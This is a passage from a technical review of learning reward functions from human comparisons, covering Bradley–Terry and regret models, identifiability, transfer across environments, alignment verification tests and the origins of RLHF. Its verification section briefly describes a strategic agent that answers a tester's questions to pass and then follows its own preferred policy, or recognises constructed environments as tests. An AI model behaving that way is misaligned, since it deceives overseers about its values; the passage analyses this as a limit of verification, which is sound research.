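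The linear program needs only one comparison between actions 2 and 3. With a negative ε_r, that answer forces action 3 above action 2. (Kim and colleagues also allow ε_r = 0, but the two actions could then tie.)

The length limit contributes a lot to the failure. It keeps any two rewards within 1.41 of each other, so under the model the evaluator errs at least 20% of the time on every question, when in fact the evaluator never errs. With a limit of 5, the first pair would have to appear more than 450 times as often as the second for the same failure to occur. The linear program has the opposite weakness. If the only comparison between actions 2 and 3 were wrong, it would rank action 2 first, no matter how many correct answers it had about the other pair.

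### The experiments

Kim and colleagues tested their method on random MDPs with 10 states, 2 actions and γ = 0.95, and repeated each test 200 times for every sample size. The true reward was 1.0 for the first action and 0.9 for the second in every state. They took the best policy under the learned reward and the best policy under the true reward, and measured how far apart their visit frequencies were on a scale from 0 to 2. This is a strict measure, since a policy that always took the wrong action would lose only a tenth of the reward.

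With demonstrations alone, the linear program generally had a smaller error than a maximum-likelihood method, even though the expert took the worse action 48% of the time. A tighter ε_g reduced the error, and adding comparisons reduced it further. Comparisons with a graded strength of preference reduced it more than plain ones.

In the test with comparisons alone, the linear program's error fell quickly as the number of answers grew, while the cautious maximum-likelihood method improved more slowly. But the simulated evaluator never erred, and Kim and colleagues set ε_r to −0.01, which made the program require a margin instead of allowing slack. The maximum-likelihood method had the same length limit of 1 as in the three-action example and allowed for mistakes that never happened. The test therefore shows the benefit of hard constraints when all the answers are right, but not how well the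 program works when some are wrong.

According to the paper's appendix, the plain comparisons in the combined test did follow the Bradley–Terry model. With rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, an evaluator following that model would pick the better of two random 20-step runs only about 54% of the time, so it is unclear why those answers helped.

The paper also bounds how far the expert can fall short of the best policy under the learned reward. With N recorded runs, the main part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Another part, (1 + B)γᴴ, depends on the length H of the runs and on B, which caps how many times more often a rival policy may visit a state-action pair than the expert does. In the experiments, H = 20 and B = 100, which makes this part about 36. Any two policies differ by at most 2 on that scale, so the bound is too loose to restrict the expert's shortfall in these experiments.

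### The guarantee for new answers

Another of Kim and colleagues' theorems concerns answers that the learner hasn't seen. If a reward satisfies all N comparisons to within ε_r, the theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that it misses a new one by ε_r or more is at most

√(log(1/δ) / (2N)).

With 200 answers and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 8.7%. It doesn't include the number of weights, which is suspicious because a learner with more weights can fit more answers by chance.

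The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent observations is likely to be from its true mean. Each observation here is whether the reward disagrees with a given answer. The observations are independent if the learner picks the reward before seeing the answers, but this learner picks it because it fits them, so the reward can match those answers well even if it is inaccurate.

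The theorem, as stated, fails when the evaluator answers by tossing a coin. The test problem has 20 state-action pairs. Trajectories of equal length have the same total number of discounted visits, so their difference vectors vary in only 19 dimensions. If 19 difference vectors are linearly independent, some reward fits all 19 answers, whatever they are. The theorem would then limit the chance of predicting the next answer wrongly to 28%, but that chance is 50%.

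A valid bound has to cover every reward that the learner could have chosen, so it requires more answers as the number of weights grows. Alternatively, the designer can hold some answers out of training and apply Hoeffding's inequality to those. Both methods require the pairs to be a random sample, which they aren't when the learner chooses its questions.

### Mistakes with a pattern

The Bradley–Terry model assumes people make the most mistakes when two behaviours have similar rewards, but mistakes can follow other patterns. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated evaluators whose mistakes depended on features of the clips they compared. Some confused clips that looked alike, while others made more mistakes when the robot's joint forces differed greatly between the two clips. They corrupted 10% to 40% of the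 answers in simulated walking and running tasks, and trained robots with a method that detects and discards suspicious answers.

That method was designed for mistakes that are equally likely on every question. It did much worse with some of the patterned mistakes, and methods that didn't try to clean the data beat it in most settings. But with the simulated walker, mistakes related to joint forces were slightly easier to handle than uniform ones. The method may have failed because patterned mistakes are consistent with one another, so a learner can fit a wrong reward to them and then discard the correct answers as likely errors.

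Sometimes a strange answer isn't a mistake at all. A is five units faster than C, while C is three units quieter and has five more units of battery, and an evaluator may honestly be unable to say which matters more. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let evaluators answer that two options are equally good or that they are incomparable. Let δ be the list of differences in value, one for each of k objectives. Their model makes the probability of each answer proportional to the exponential of its score:

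| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | ½ Σ δᵢ |
| Second is better | −½ Σ δᵢ |
| Equally good | a |
| Incomparable | c√k × (standard deviation of the δᵢ) + b |

The numbers a, b and c describe the evaluator. For A against C, δ is (2.5, −0.9, −1.0). With a = 0.1, b = 0 and c = 1, the evaluator calls the two incomparable 84% of the time. When the evaluator does pick one, A wins 65% of the time, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the learner forces a choice, it observes the 65% preference for A but not how often the evaluator would call the two incomparable.

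The extra answers make the weights harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that the fitting problem is never convex for a model of this kind with two or more objectives, so a solver may get stuck at a poor solution. The learner also ends up with several rewards instead of one, and somebody still has to decide how to trade them off.

### Evaluators who judge the decisions

So far, a better behaviour has meant one with more total reward, but people don't always judge short clips this way. Suppose a van gets a reward of −1 for every step. In one clip it drives two steps towards its destination, and in another it drives two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, but most people would prefer the first.

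Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this the clip's regret. When nothing is random, it is

regret = V\*(first state) − (total reward in the clip + V\*(last state)),

where V\*(s) is the best return possible from state s. The van that drives away from its destination has a positive regret, since it ends up with further to go, while the other has none. When outcomes are random, the regret adds up how much worse each action was, on average, than the best action available. Buying a lottery ticket then counts against the buyer even if the ticket wins. The preference probability is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in regret in place of the difference in reward.

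Knox and colleagues tested both models with workers recruited online, who first learned to play a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid with known payoffs. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured how well each model predicted answers it hadn't seen, using the average of −log(probability given to the actual answer):

| Model | Loss |
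|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Total reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

A lower loss is better. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57%, so regret was the better model, but neither model predicted individual answers well. Even among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more.

The regret model also learned rewards better from small sets of these answers. With large sets, both models led to nearly optimal driving. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the total-reward model, which did worse than driving at random without those pairs.

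Comparisons of total reward leave out some information even if the evaluator never errs. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. An evaluator who compares single outcomes will prefer winning to safety and safety to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the risky action is worth taking only if the prize is 11. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best policies, but that comparisons based on total reward may not.

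Regret is hard to use with linear programming, however, because the best return V\*(s) is a maximum over policies and so depends nonlinearly on the weights. An answer therefore no longer divides the space of possible weights along a flat plane. Knox and colleagues estimate V\* from the feature expectations of a fixed list of policies and fit the weights by gradient descent.

The problem disappears when the evaluator compares whole policies with the same starting states. Both policies then have the same best possible value, which cancels, so the difference in regret equals the difference in value. The same is true of two complete trajectories that start in the same state if nothing is random. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories for this reason, but notes that this makes it harder to tell which part of a trajectory the evaluator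 liked.

If people judge clips by regret but the learner assumes they judge by total reward, it learns the advantage instead of the reward. The advantage measures how much worse each action is than the best one in its state. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this mistake. A perfectly learned advantage still leads to the right policy in the same environment, because the best actions score zero and all others score less. If the environment changes, the best actions may change too, and the robot can choose badly if it still uses the old scores.

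The regret model assumes that evaluators can recognise the best behaviour and expect it to continue. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) argues that people also consider what the machine can do. For example, a fast route along a cliff is a good choice for a perfect driver but a terrible choice for a clumsy one. In an experiment, one group watched a video of a simulated car driving well and another watched it crash, then both compared clips of legal driving. The group that saw the crashes chose the cautious clip more often (p = 0.015, with 46 people per group). The effect was small, the analysis kept only answers that people were extremely confident about, and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video.

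Designers can also try to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught some people to judge clips by total reward and others by regret. Each group's answers moved towards the model it had been taught. When a new group had to apply the training to a different game, the training worked for total reward but not for regret, perhaps because regret takes more effort to work out. Simply rewording the question helped in some settings.

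### Noise or a missing feature

An evaluator who consistently cares about a feature that isn't on the learner's list can look like one who makes random mistakes. The evaluator who disliked hearing the robot pass a meeting gave opposite answers on quiet days and meeting days, although the listed features were the same on both. If the two answers are equally common, the Bradley–Terry model fits best when it gives each a probability of ½, as it would for an evaluator who answered at random.

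*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* suggests estimating the reliability β together with the weights instead of fixing it. The paper does this for demonstrations and physical corrections, but the same calculation works for comparisons. If some weights explain the answers well, the estimate of β is high. If β is low for every choice of weights, either the evaluator is careless or the learner's list of features can't express what the evaluator wants.

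A low β doesn't show which of these is true. The paper also warns that a missing feature can be mistaken for slight noise, especially when the robot has many possible rewards to choose from, because one of them will usually explain the latest input fairly well. The paper predicts that only much more input, and more varied input, would reveal the problem. Its experiments covered only arm movements with a few features.

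Repeating questions can help separate the two explanations. Suppose the learner asks the evaluator to compare the short route with the detour on five quiet days and five meeting days. The evaluator picks the short route on all the quiet days and the detour on all the meeting days. If the answers were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of complete agreement within both groups would be 1 in 256. People may remember their earlier answers, so it is better to vary the details of the question while keeping the trade-off the same.

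The learner can find such a pattern only if it has recorded more than its features, since those don't distinguish the two kinds of day. Times, places and video of the runs would let a designer look for what the surprising answers have in common. Even a clear pattern may have a cause other than a missing feature, such as an evaluator who judges by regret. The designer can add the suspected feature, fit the weights again and check whether β rises on new answers. The answers must be new because almost any extra feature will improve the fit to the old ones.

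## Checking the inferred reward before using it

Even if the evaluator never makes a mistake, the list of features is complete, and the learner has asked every question it can, more than one reward function will fit all the answers. Some of the differences between these functions never affect the robot's behaviour, while others affect it only when its surroundings change.

### What comparisons leave open

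Comparisons without errors can't reveal the scale of the reward, and errors reveal it only if the learner knows the evaluator's reliability, β.

Comparisons between runs of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step either, because both totals rise by the same amount. The constant matters when the lengths differ. When crowded corridors have a weight of −0.05, the parcel robot's three-step short route is worth 0.72 and its five-step detour 0.66. If the learned reward includes an extra 0.1 for every step until delivery, the short route gains 0.27 and the detour 0.41, so the robot takes the detour. In a task that never ends, all policies gain the same amount, so the constant is harmless.

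Potential-based shaping is harder to spot. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run of n steps, most of these additions cancel, and the total changes by

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If every run starts in the same room and ends with a delivery, where the potential is zero, every total changes by the same amount and no preference changes.

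For example, suppose the corridor has a potential of 10 and everywhere else has a potential of zero. With γ = 0.9, the robot gets an extra 9 for entering the corridor and loses 10 for leaving it. If it leaves one step later, discounting reduces that loss to 9, so a complete trip is worth the same as before. But a one-step clip that ends in the corridor is worth 9 more than before, so short clips can reveal a difference that doesn't show up in complete trips. The bonus also stops cancelling if somebody reuses the reward with a different discount factor. With γ = 0.5, passing through the corridor would earn an extra 9 − 5 = 4.

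Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited comparisons can determine when the reward may depend in any way on the state, the action and the next state:

| What the evaluator compares | Evaluator | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Clips that start anywhere | Bradley–Terry, known β | Rewards for impossible moves |
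| Complete runs | Bradley–Terry, known β | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; rewards for moves the robot can never reach |
| Lotteries over complete runs | Never errs | The same, and the scale |
| Clips that start anywhere | Never errs | Scale and impossible moves; in some environments, more |

Here too, an evaluator who makes mistakes reveals more than one who doesn't. If the learner repeatedly asks the evaluator to compare a single step with a clip of length zero, which has zero reward, the frequency of each answer reveals that step's reward. With β = 1, a step chosen 73% of the time has a reward of 1.

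Even answers without errors only rank the behaviours. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, the ranking is enough to fix the ratio between two rewards. If one action is worth 1, and taking it twice is exactly as good as taking the other action once, then with γ = 0.9 the other action must be worth 1.9. But a ranking may not determine the best policy, as with the gamble whose prize might be 9 or 11.

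Building the reward from a short list of features rules out many of these alternatives. A reward based only on speed, quiet and battery can't include a bonus for entering the corridor unless some combination of those features happens to produce one.

### Features that come apart in a new building

Suppose the robot's reward depends on two features, quiet and smoothness. In the old building, carpeted corridors are quiet and smooth, and concrete ones are neither, so the three possible routes have totals of (6, 6), (4, 4) and (2, 2). The true weights are 0.8 for quiet and 0.2 for smoothness. But any non-negative weights that sum to 1 give the routes values of 6, 4 and 2, so a learner with weights of 0.2 for quiet and 0.8 for smoothness predicts every answer correctly.

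A new building has a quiet but bumpy garden path and a smooth hall that echoes:

| Route | Quiet | Smoothness | True value | Value under (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden path | 6 | 4 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Hall | 3 | 7 | 3.8 | 6.2 |

The robot takes the hall and loses 1.8. Equal weights wouldn't have been safe either, because they make the two routes tie at 5.

More questions in the old building wouldn't have helped, because even a complete ranking of the routes there doesn't separate quiet from smoothness. A single comparison of the garden path with the hall would show which has the larger weight. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. If two environments have the same features and true weights, but feature totals can differ in some direction only in the second, then some wrong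 weights fit unlimited feedback from the first and conflict with feedback from the second.

Larian and colleagues tested the value of varied environments on 50 small gridworlds that had the same reward but different layouts, holding out 10 for testing. A simulated teacher who knew the reward picked layouts that complemented one another, then picked questions within them. Acting on the learned reward led to no loss in the held-out gridworlds, whereas the same number of randomly chosen questions did lead to losses. When the questions were comparisons, the random ones came from 7.2 layouts on average and the teacher's from 6.3, so the benefit didn't come from using more layouts. The teacher's choices relied on knowing the reward, so a designer who doesn't know it can't choose this well.

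A learned reward can also fail in a new environment where familiar outcomes have different probabilities. Suppose each push by a robot has a 50% chance of opening a door. A reward of 1 when the door opens and −1 when it sticks averages zero per push, the same as no reward, so comparing policies in that building can't distinguish the two rewards. If the door in the next building opens 90% of the time, a push averages 0.8 under the first reward and still zero under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from such averages could take any value for a state and action whose outcome probabilities have changed. Comparing individual runs helps, since the evaluator can see the door open in one and stick in the other. The problem disappears if the true reward depends only on the state and action and the designer restricts the learned reward in the same way.

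A learned reward can fail in a new environment even when the training environments are varied enough, in theory, for it to transfer. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example where the demonstrations come from two environments that meet a formal condition for transfer. The experts are only approximately optimal, and the learned reward performs very poorly in a third environment.

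### Learning over a series of tasks

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make changes of environment part of the learning process. A person has hidden weights that stay the same in every task, covering matters such as courtesy to other drivers. Each task adds known weights of its own, such as a reward for parking. The starting state and the effects of actions may also change. Each round has three steps:

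1. The learner sees the task and proposes a policy.
2. If the policy is within ε of the best, the person accepts it.
3. Otherwise the learner has made a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best policy.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains the hidden weights w*, and acts as if its centre c were the truth. Let R be the task's known weights, μ* the feature expectations of the demonstration, and μ those of the learner's proposal. After a mistake, the learner knows that

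(w* + R)·(μ* − μ) > ε

(c + R)·(μ* − μ) ≤ 0.

The first line holds because the proposal fell short by more than ε, and the second because the proposal was the best policy for the centre. Subtracting one line from the other removes R and leaves (w* − c)·(μ* − μ) > ε. The true weights therefore lie on one side of a plane through the centre, so the learner discards the other half and finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half.

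Each mistake multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), where d is the number of weights. The cuts never remove weights within ε/2 of the true ones, so the shrinking has to stop. If the weights start between −1 and 1 and the sizes of each policy's feature totals add up to at most 1, the learner makes at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

mistakes. With three weights and ε = 0.1, that is 101.

Any learner makes at least roughly d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. To prove this, Amin and colleagues imagine an adversary who tests one weight at a time and sets the task's reward so that the learner has about an even chance of being wrong. Each pass through all d weights causes about d/2 mistakes and halves the range of each weight, and the adversary can make about log(1/ε) passes.

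The upper bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. A robot that works only in the carpeted building could go for years without a mistake and still have the wrong weights when it moves to another building.

The learner needs far fewer demonstrations if it picks the tasks. Amin and colleagues give every state an unknown reward between −1 and 1, except for one reference state with a reward of zero. In each other state, the person can stay or move to the reference state. The learner adds a known reward to each state, and the person's choice shows whether that state's total reward is above or below zero. Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once, so seven are enough to find all the rewards to within 0.01, however many states there are.

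In an intermediate case, the environment is fixed and the learner can change only the task's reward. The accuracy then depends on how much the feature totals vary in the direction where they vary least. For quiet and smoothness in the carpeted building, this variation is zero, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The method needs a person who can demonstrate the best policy after a mistake, but the subtraction also works for any other policy that beats the proposal by more than ε. An evaluator who can only compare policies could therefore provide the same cuts, as long as someone finds such a policy to show them.

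### A short test for another agent

Checking an agent can take fewer questions than learning a reward. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) design a test for an agent that already has a reward or policy. They call the agent aligned in an environment if its policy is optimal there under the person's reward.

Suppose a tester knows that the right weights for parcel delivery are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). A second robot, with unknown weights w, will choose among policies A to E. The best choice is D, and the robot will make it if

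−2w₁ + 3w₂ + w₃ > 0 (D over A)

w₁ − w₂ + 2w₃ > 0 (D over B)

3w₁ − 4w₃ > 0 (D over C)

−w₁ + 3w₃ > 0 (D over E).

The inequalities are strict because a robot that rated D and A equally might follow A. The tester can check the inequalities directly if the robot reports its weights, or can ask the robot the four questions.

In a full MDP, the test has one inequality for each state, each best action in it, and each worse action. Many are redundant, and linear programming finds them. For example, the difference vector for A over C is (5, −3, −5). To check whether A over B and B over C already imply this answer, the tester solves

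minimise 5w₁ − 3w₂ − 5w₃

subject to 3w₁ − 4w₂ + w₃ ≥ 0 and 2w₁ + w₂ − 6w₃ ≥ 0,

with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The minimum is zero, so no weights that satisfy the other two answers can violate this one, and the tester can drop it. A negative minimum would mean that the question was needed. The tester goes through the list once, deleting each redundant question before checking the next. All four questions about D are necessary.

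Brown and colleagues prove that if an agent passes the test, every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the person's. The proof assumes that the agent's reward is linear in the same features as the person's, and that the agent acts exactly optimally under it. It covers only the environment used to build the test. Failing is weaker evidence, because an agent might rank one of several actions that are equally good under the person's reward too low, yet always choose another of them.

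The tests can be very short. In a gridworld with an island, where the reward was 50 for the goal, −1 for each ordinary cell and −50 for water, two comparisons were enough to verify any exactly rational agent. One checked that the agent preferred reaching the goal to wandering, and the other that it preferred ordinary cells to water. A similar world with lava also needed two. In random gridworlds, no misaligned agent passed the tests that used trajectory comparisons, but some did pass tests that only checked the agent's action in selected states.

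A person who can't write down the reward can build an approximate test from the answers given while a learner was inferring that reward. This test may be too strict. If it included the answer that A is better than B, it would fail a robot with weights of (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) for preferring B to A, even though that robot would always choose D. Brown and colleagues also remove questions where the estimated gap in value is small, so that slightly different agents can pass, but removing too many questions lets bad agents pass as well.

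They tried this in a driving simulator with a simulated person. The best tests classified every reward correctly, and one needed only six of the 100 questions the simulated person had answered. But a reward counted as aligned if it gave the right answers to a much larger set of comparisons, so the result is more about agreement on answers than about driving. In a pilot with real preferences, which the researchers supplied themselves, accuracy peaked at 72% on a set of rewards chosen so that roughly half were aligned. The researchers judged whether each reward was aligned by looking at one trajectory optimised for it.

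A tester who can build environments can design a test that covers every environment with the same states and true reward. Suppose the person's rewards are scaled so that the worst state has 0 and the best has 1, and some state has 0.6. In the first test environment, the agent can stay in that state or take a gamble with a 55% chance of the best state and a 45% chance of the worst. The second raises the chance of the best state to 65%. An agent that stays in the first and gambles in the second must value the state at between 0.55 and 0.65. Each environment tests every state at once, so two complete policies are enough. With γ = 0.9, errors of at most 0.05 in the scaled rewards limit the loss in value to 1, out of a maximum possible value of 10.

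All of these proofs assume that the same reward produces the agent's answers and its later behaviour. A strategic agent can violate this assumption. Suppose a robot's weights are (0.9, 0.1, 0), so it would follow A. If it knows the tester's weights, it can work out the expected answers, pass the test, and still follow A afterwards. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the robot can answer those in the same way. The two constructed environments also fail if the agent recognises them as a test.

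Watching an agent's actions can't prove that it is aligned. A policy that picks a wrong action on 1% of its visits to a state has a 37% chance of passing 100 checks in that state. Checking is easier for a designer who has just inferred a linear reward, because the designer can read the weights and the robot's planner can use exactly those weights.

### An order for the checks

The easiest check is to test the learned reward on held-out comparisons, because this requires no new policy. The designer sets aside answers about a random sample of the choices the robot will face and counts how many the learned reward predicts correctly. If it predicts 95 out of 100, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 17%.

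Mistakes on near-ties matter little, so the designer should also look at the size of each predicted gap. Ellis and colleagues use the log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. They recommend checking the reward on runs of the real robot, even if people gave their answers in a simulator.

A learned reward can predict the evaluator's answers well and still lead to bad behaviour, as the reaching arm that spun past its target showed. The next check is to find the best policy for the learned reward and show its behaviour to the evaluator beside the best behaviour from the earlier comparisons, because optimisation can produce behaviour unlike anything the evaluator has judged. If the evaluator prefers the old behaviour, the designer should compare the learned values of the two. If the old behaviour also has the higher learned value, the policy search failed. If the new behaviour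 has the higher value, the reward is wrong, and the evaluator's answer should be added as a constraint on it.

Changing the environment comes last because it takes the most work. The designer can start with the difference vectors from all the comparisons and look for directions in which they hardly vary. In the carpeted building, every difference is a multiple of (1, 1), so the designer needs a place where quiet and smoothness vary separately. The designer can also find this gap without asking another question, by computing maximum regret. It is zero for the best route in the old building, but 3 for both the garden path and the hall in the new one. The evaluator should then compare those two routes. Once the designer has used that answer to correct the weights, it no longer counts as held out, so the next check needs new answers.

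## What reward learning from human feedback kept and changed

The parcel robot's reward has three weights, and a few answers are enough to choose among its policies. A chatbot's reward has to cover replies to any prompt, and nobody can list all the features that make a reply good. Such tasks usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. RLHF still learns a reward from comparisons and then looks for a policy that does well under it, but it represents the reward with a neural network instead of a weighted sum of listed features.

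### From whole runs to short clips

One step towards RLHF came from work on robot swarms. A designer may know how a swarm should behave as a whole but be unable to write a reward for each robot or demonstrate what it should do. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag published a method for this problem in 2011 and built on it in *APRIL* (2012). The robot shows one run, and the evaluator says whether it is better than the best run so far. The robot then updates its estimate of what the evaluator likes and searches for a better policy.

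Nobody has to list the features. A clustering algorithm groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into typical situations, and the features u of a run are the fractions of time spent in each. The value of a run is w·u, and the weights come from a quadratic program:

minimise ½|w|² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to w·(u(preferred) − u(rejected)) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every answer i.

This is the program for the shortest weight vector, with slack added. The constant C sets the price of overruling an answer.

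*APRIL* added a rule for choosing the next run to show. For each candidate, the learner takes the higher of the candidate's value and the current best run's value, and averages this over the consistent weights. It shows the candidate with the highest average because that one is most likely to lead to a good policy, even if another would reveal more about the weights. Akrour and colleagues could only approximate this average. They tested the method on choosing cancer drug doses and on driving an underpowered car up a hill, using a formula to judge the runs. In both tasks it matched Abbeel and Ng's loop after 15 comparisons. That loop needed only two iterations for the drug doses and about seven for the car, but it started from an expert's demonstration.

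Fractions of time describe a run well only if it is fairly long. Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used short clips instead in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. The two clips started from the same state and were often only ten steps long. They assumed that the evaluator prefers whichever clip is closer to what some target policy would do, and inferred that policy directly, without a reward. Under one of their rules for choosing questions, the learner draws two policies from its current beliefs and asks about them if they would behave differently. Under another, it picks the question that should change those beliefs the most. They tested the rules with a program that simulated all the answers. With the car on the hill, the learner needed more than 500 random questions to match 50 chosen by the second rule. Choosing questions was barely better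 than asking random ones when the task was to balance a bicycle or swing a two-link robot upright.

In 2017, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues reviewed the field in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They point out that a designer who writes a reward by hand must think about how it affects both the progress of learning and the final behaviour.

### Training the reward and the policy together

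Christiano and colleagues described their 2017 method as the same basic approach as Akrour's, scaled up to tasks with no hand-written features. It trains two neural networks, one for the policy and one for the reward, through three processes that run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
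2. The program picks pairs of short clips from the policy's behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. The reward network trains on the answers collected so far.

For Atari games, the reward network takes the last four frames of the screen as input, with the score blacked out. The network gives each frame a reward, and the total over a clip replaces w·μ in the Bradley–Terry model. Training reduces the sum of −log(probability of the person's actual answer), which is the maximum-likelihood method from the linear case with a network in place of the weights. A tie counts as half a preference for each clip, and the program discards a pair if the person can't compare the clips.

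They made one change to the model. Under Bradley–Terry, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap grows, but a person may press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. They therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random:

P(first preferred) = 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.05.

This probability never falls below 0.05, so no single answer can add more than log 20, or about 3, to the loss. Without the change, an answer that contradicts a gap of 10 would add 10.

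The two clips usually began in different states, which makes it unclear whether a person is judging the events or the situation. The instructions therefore told the contractors to consider only what they saw in the clip, and the Atari instructions added that they should ignore how the player had got there. These instructions push people towards judging by total reward, as the model assumes, and away from the regret-based judgements that Knox and colleagues later found.

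The number of comparisons was far larger than in the linear experiments:

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Often close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning in most, but failure in Q*bert |
| Backflips | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Success |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Success for much of the time |

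The researchers themselves answered the questions for the last three tasks, so those results don't show what untrained evaluators could achieve. In the ordinary version of the driving game, human answers led to better play than the true reward did, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car.

The robot tasks didn't need a neural reward. Their true rewards were quadratic functions of the inputs, so a linear reward would have worked if its features had included the inputs and all their squares and products. With 20 inputs, that makes 230 features. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that a simpler approach would have been enough for these tasks, but they wanted one that also worked for tasks like the backflip.

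To choose questions, they trained three reward networks on different random samples of the answers. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which the networks' predictions varied most. In some tasks, this rule led to worse performance than choosing questions at random. They called it a crude approximation and suggested that a learner should ideally ask the question with the highest expected value of information. Better selection might not have saved much money, since five thousand answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing for one Atari game cost about $25.

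The timing of the questions mattered more. If the program collected all its answers at the start, the policy later reached behaviour that the reward network had not been trained to evaluate. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. Da Silva and colleagues' loop guards against this in the same way as the full method, by basing its questions on the policies that currently look best.

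The table compares the two methods:

| | Linear reward and linear programming | Neural reward (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The designer lists them | The network learns them from observations |
| What the evaluator compares | Policies, whole trajectories or invented totals | Clips of one or two seconds |
| How an answer enters | As a linear constraint on the weights | As a term in a loss that training reduces |
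| Uncertainty | The exact set of consistent weights | Disagreement among three networks |
| When to stop | When maximum regret is small enough | When the budget for answers runs out |
| Guarantees | A limit on the loss, if the answers and features are right | None for the final policy |

The linear method's guarantees, like those for demonstrators who fall short of the best policy, come from considering every reward function that fits the data. Many neural network reward functions also fit the data, but no practical method can search all of them for the worst case.

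### Replies to a prompt

With language models, the evaluator compares replies to the same prompt. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the procedure behind InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. Existing models write several replies to a prompt, and a person ranks them. A reward model learns from the rankings, and the reinforcement learning algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then trains the language model to write replies that score well.

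Learning from comparisons of a language model's replies is mathematically simpler than learning from comparisons of a robot's behaviour. The prompt is the state, the whole reply is a single action, and no further states or actions follow. The learner can compute the features of the exact reply that the evaluator read, so it doesn't need to simulate runs or average feature totals.

A ranking of K replies contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking four replies gives six comparisons. A linear program would need only three constraints, one for each neighbouring pair, because those imply the rest. InstructGPT's loss uses all six pairs as if they were separate answers. The alternative models the whole ranking, assuming that the evaluator picks the best reply with probability proportional to exp(reward), then the best of the remaining replies, and so on. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge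 on the true weights when the reward is linear and the data cover enough directions. They also prove that modelling the whole ranking makes better use of a large dataset.

The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. The rest of the network converts the prompt x and the reply y into a list of numbers, φ(x, y), and the last layer computes a weighted sum, θ·φ(x, y). If the designer freezes everything except the last layer, each comparison gives

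θ·(φ(x, preferred) − φ(x, rejected)) ≥ 0.

This is the same half-space constraint as in the parcel robot example, so the same linear programs could find the weights or check whether an answer already follows from the others.

They would be less useful, though. The last layer may have thousands of weights, and with fewer comparisons than that, a mistake usually won't cause a contradiction. The designer also can't say in advance which weights should be positive, because the features have no agreed meaning. In practice, designers usually train the whole network, which changes the features as well as the weights, so the constraints are no longer linear in the unknowns.

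Comparing replies to the same prompt also leaves part of the reward undetermined. If the reward model gives every reply to one prompt an extra 5 points, no comparison changes. This does no harm when the policy only has to choose a reply, but a reply that scores 8 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a reply that scores 6 on another.

### What theory says about the frozen case

For fixed features and a true reward that is linear in them, Zhu and colleagues give a bound on the error of maximum likelihood. Let θ̂ be the learned weights, θ* the true ones, k the number of weights, and dᵢ the difference vector for answer i. If the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

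√( (1/n) Σ ((θ̂ − θ*)·dᵢ)² ) ≤ C √( (k + log(1/δ)) / n ).

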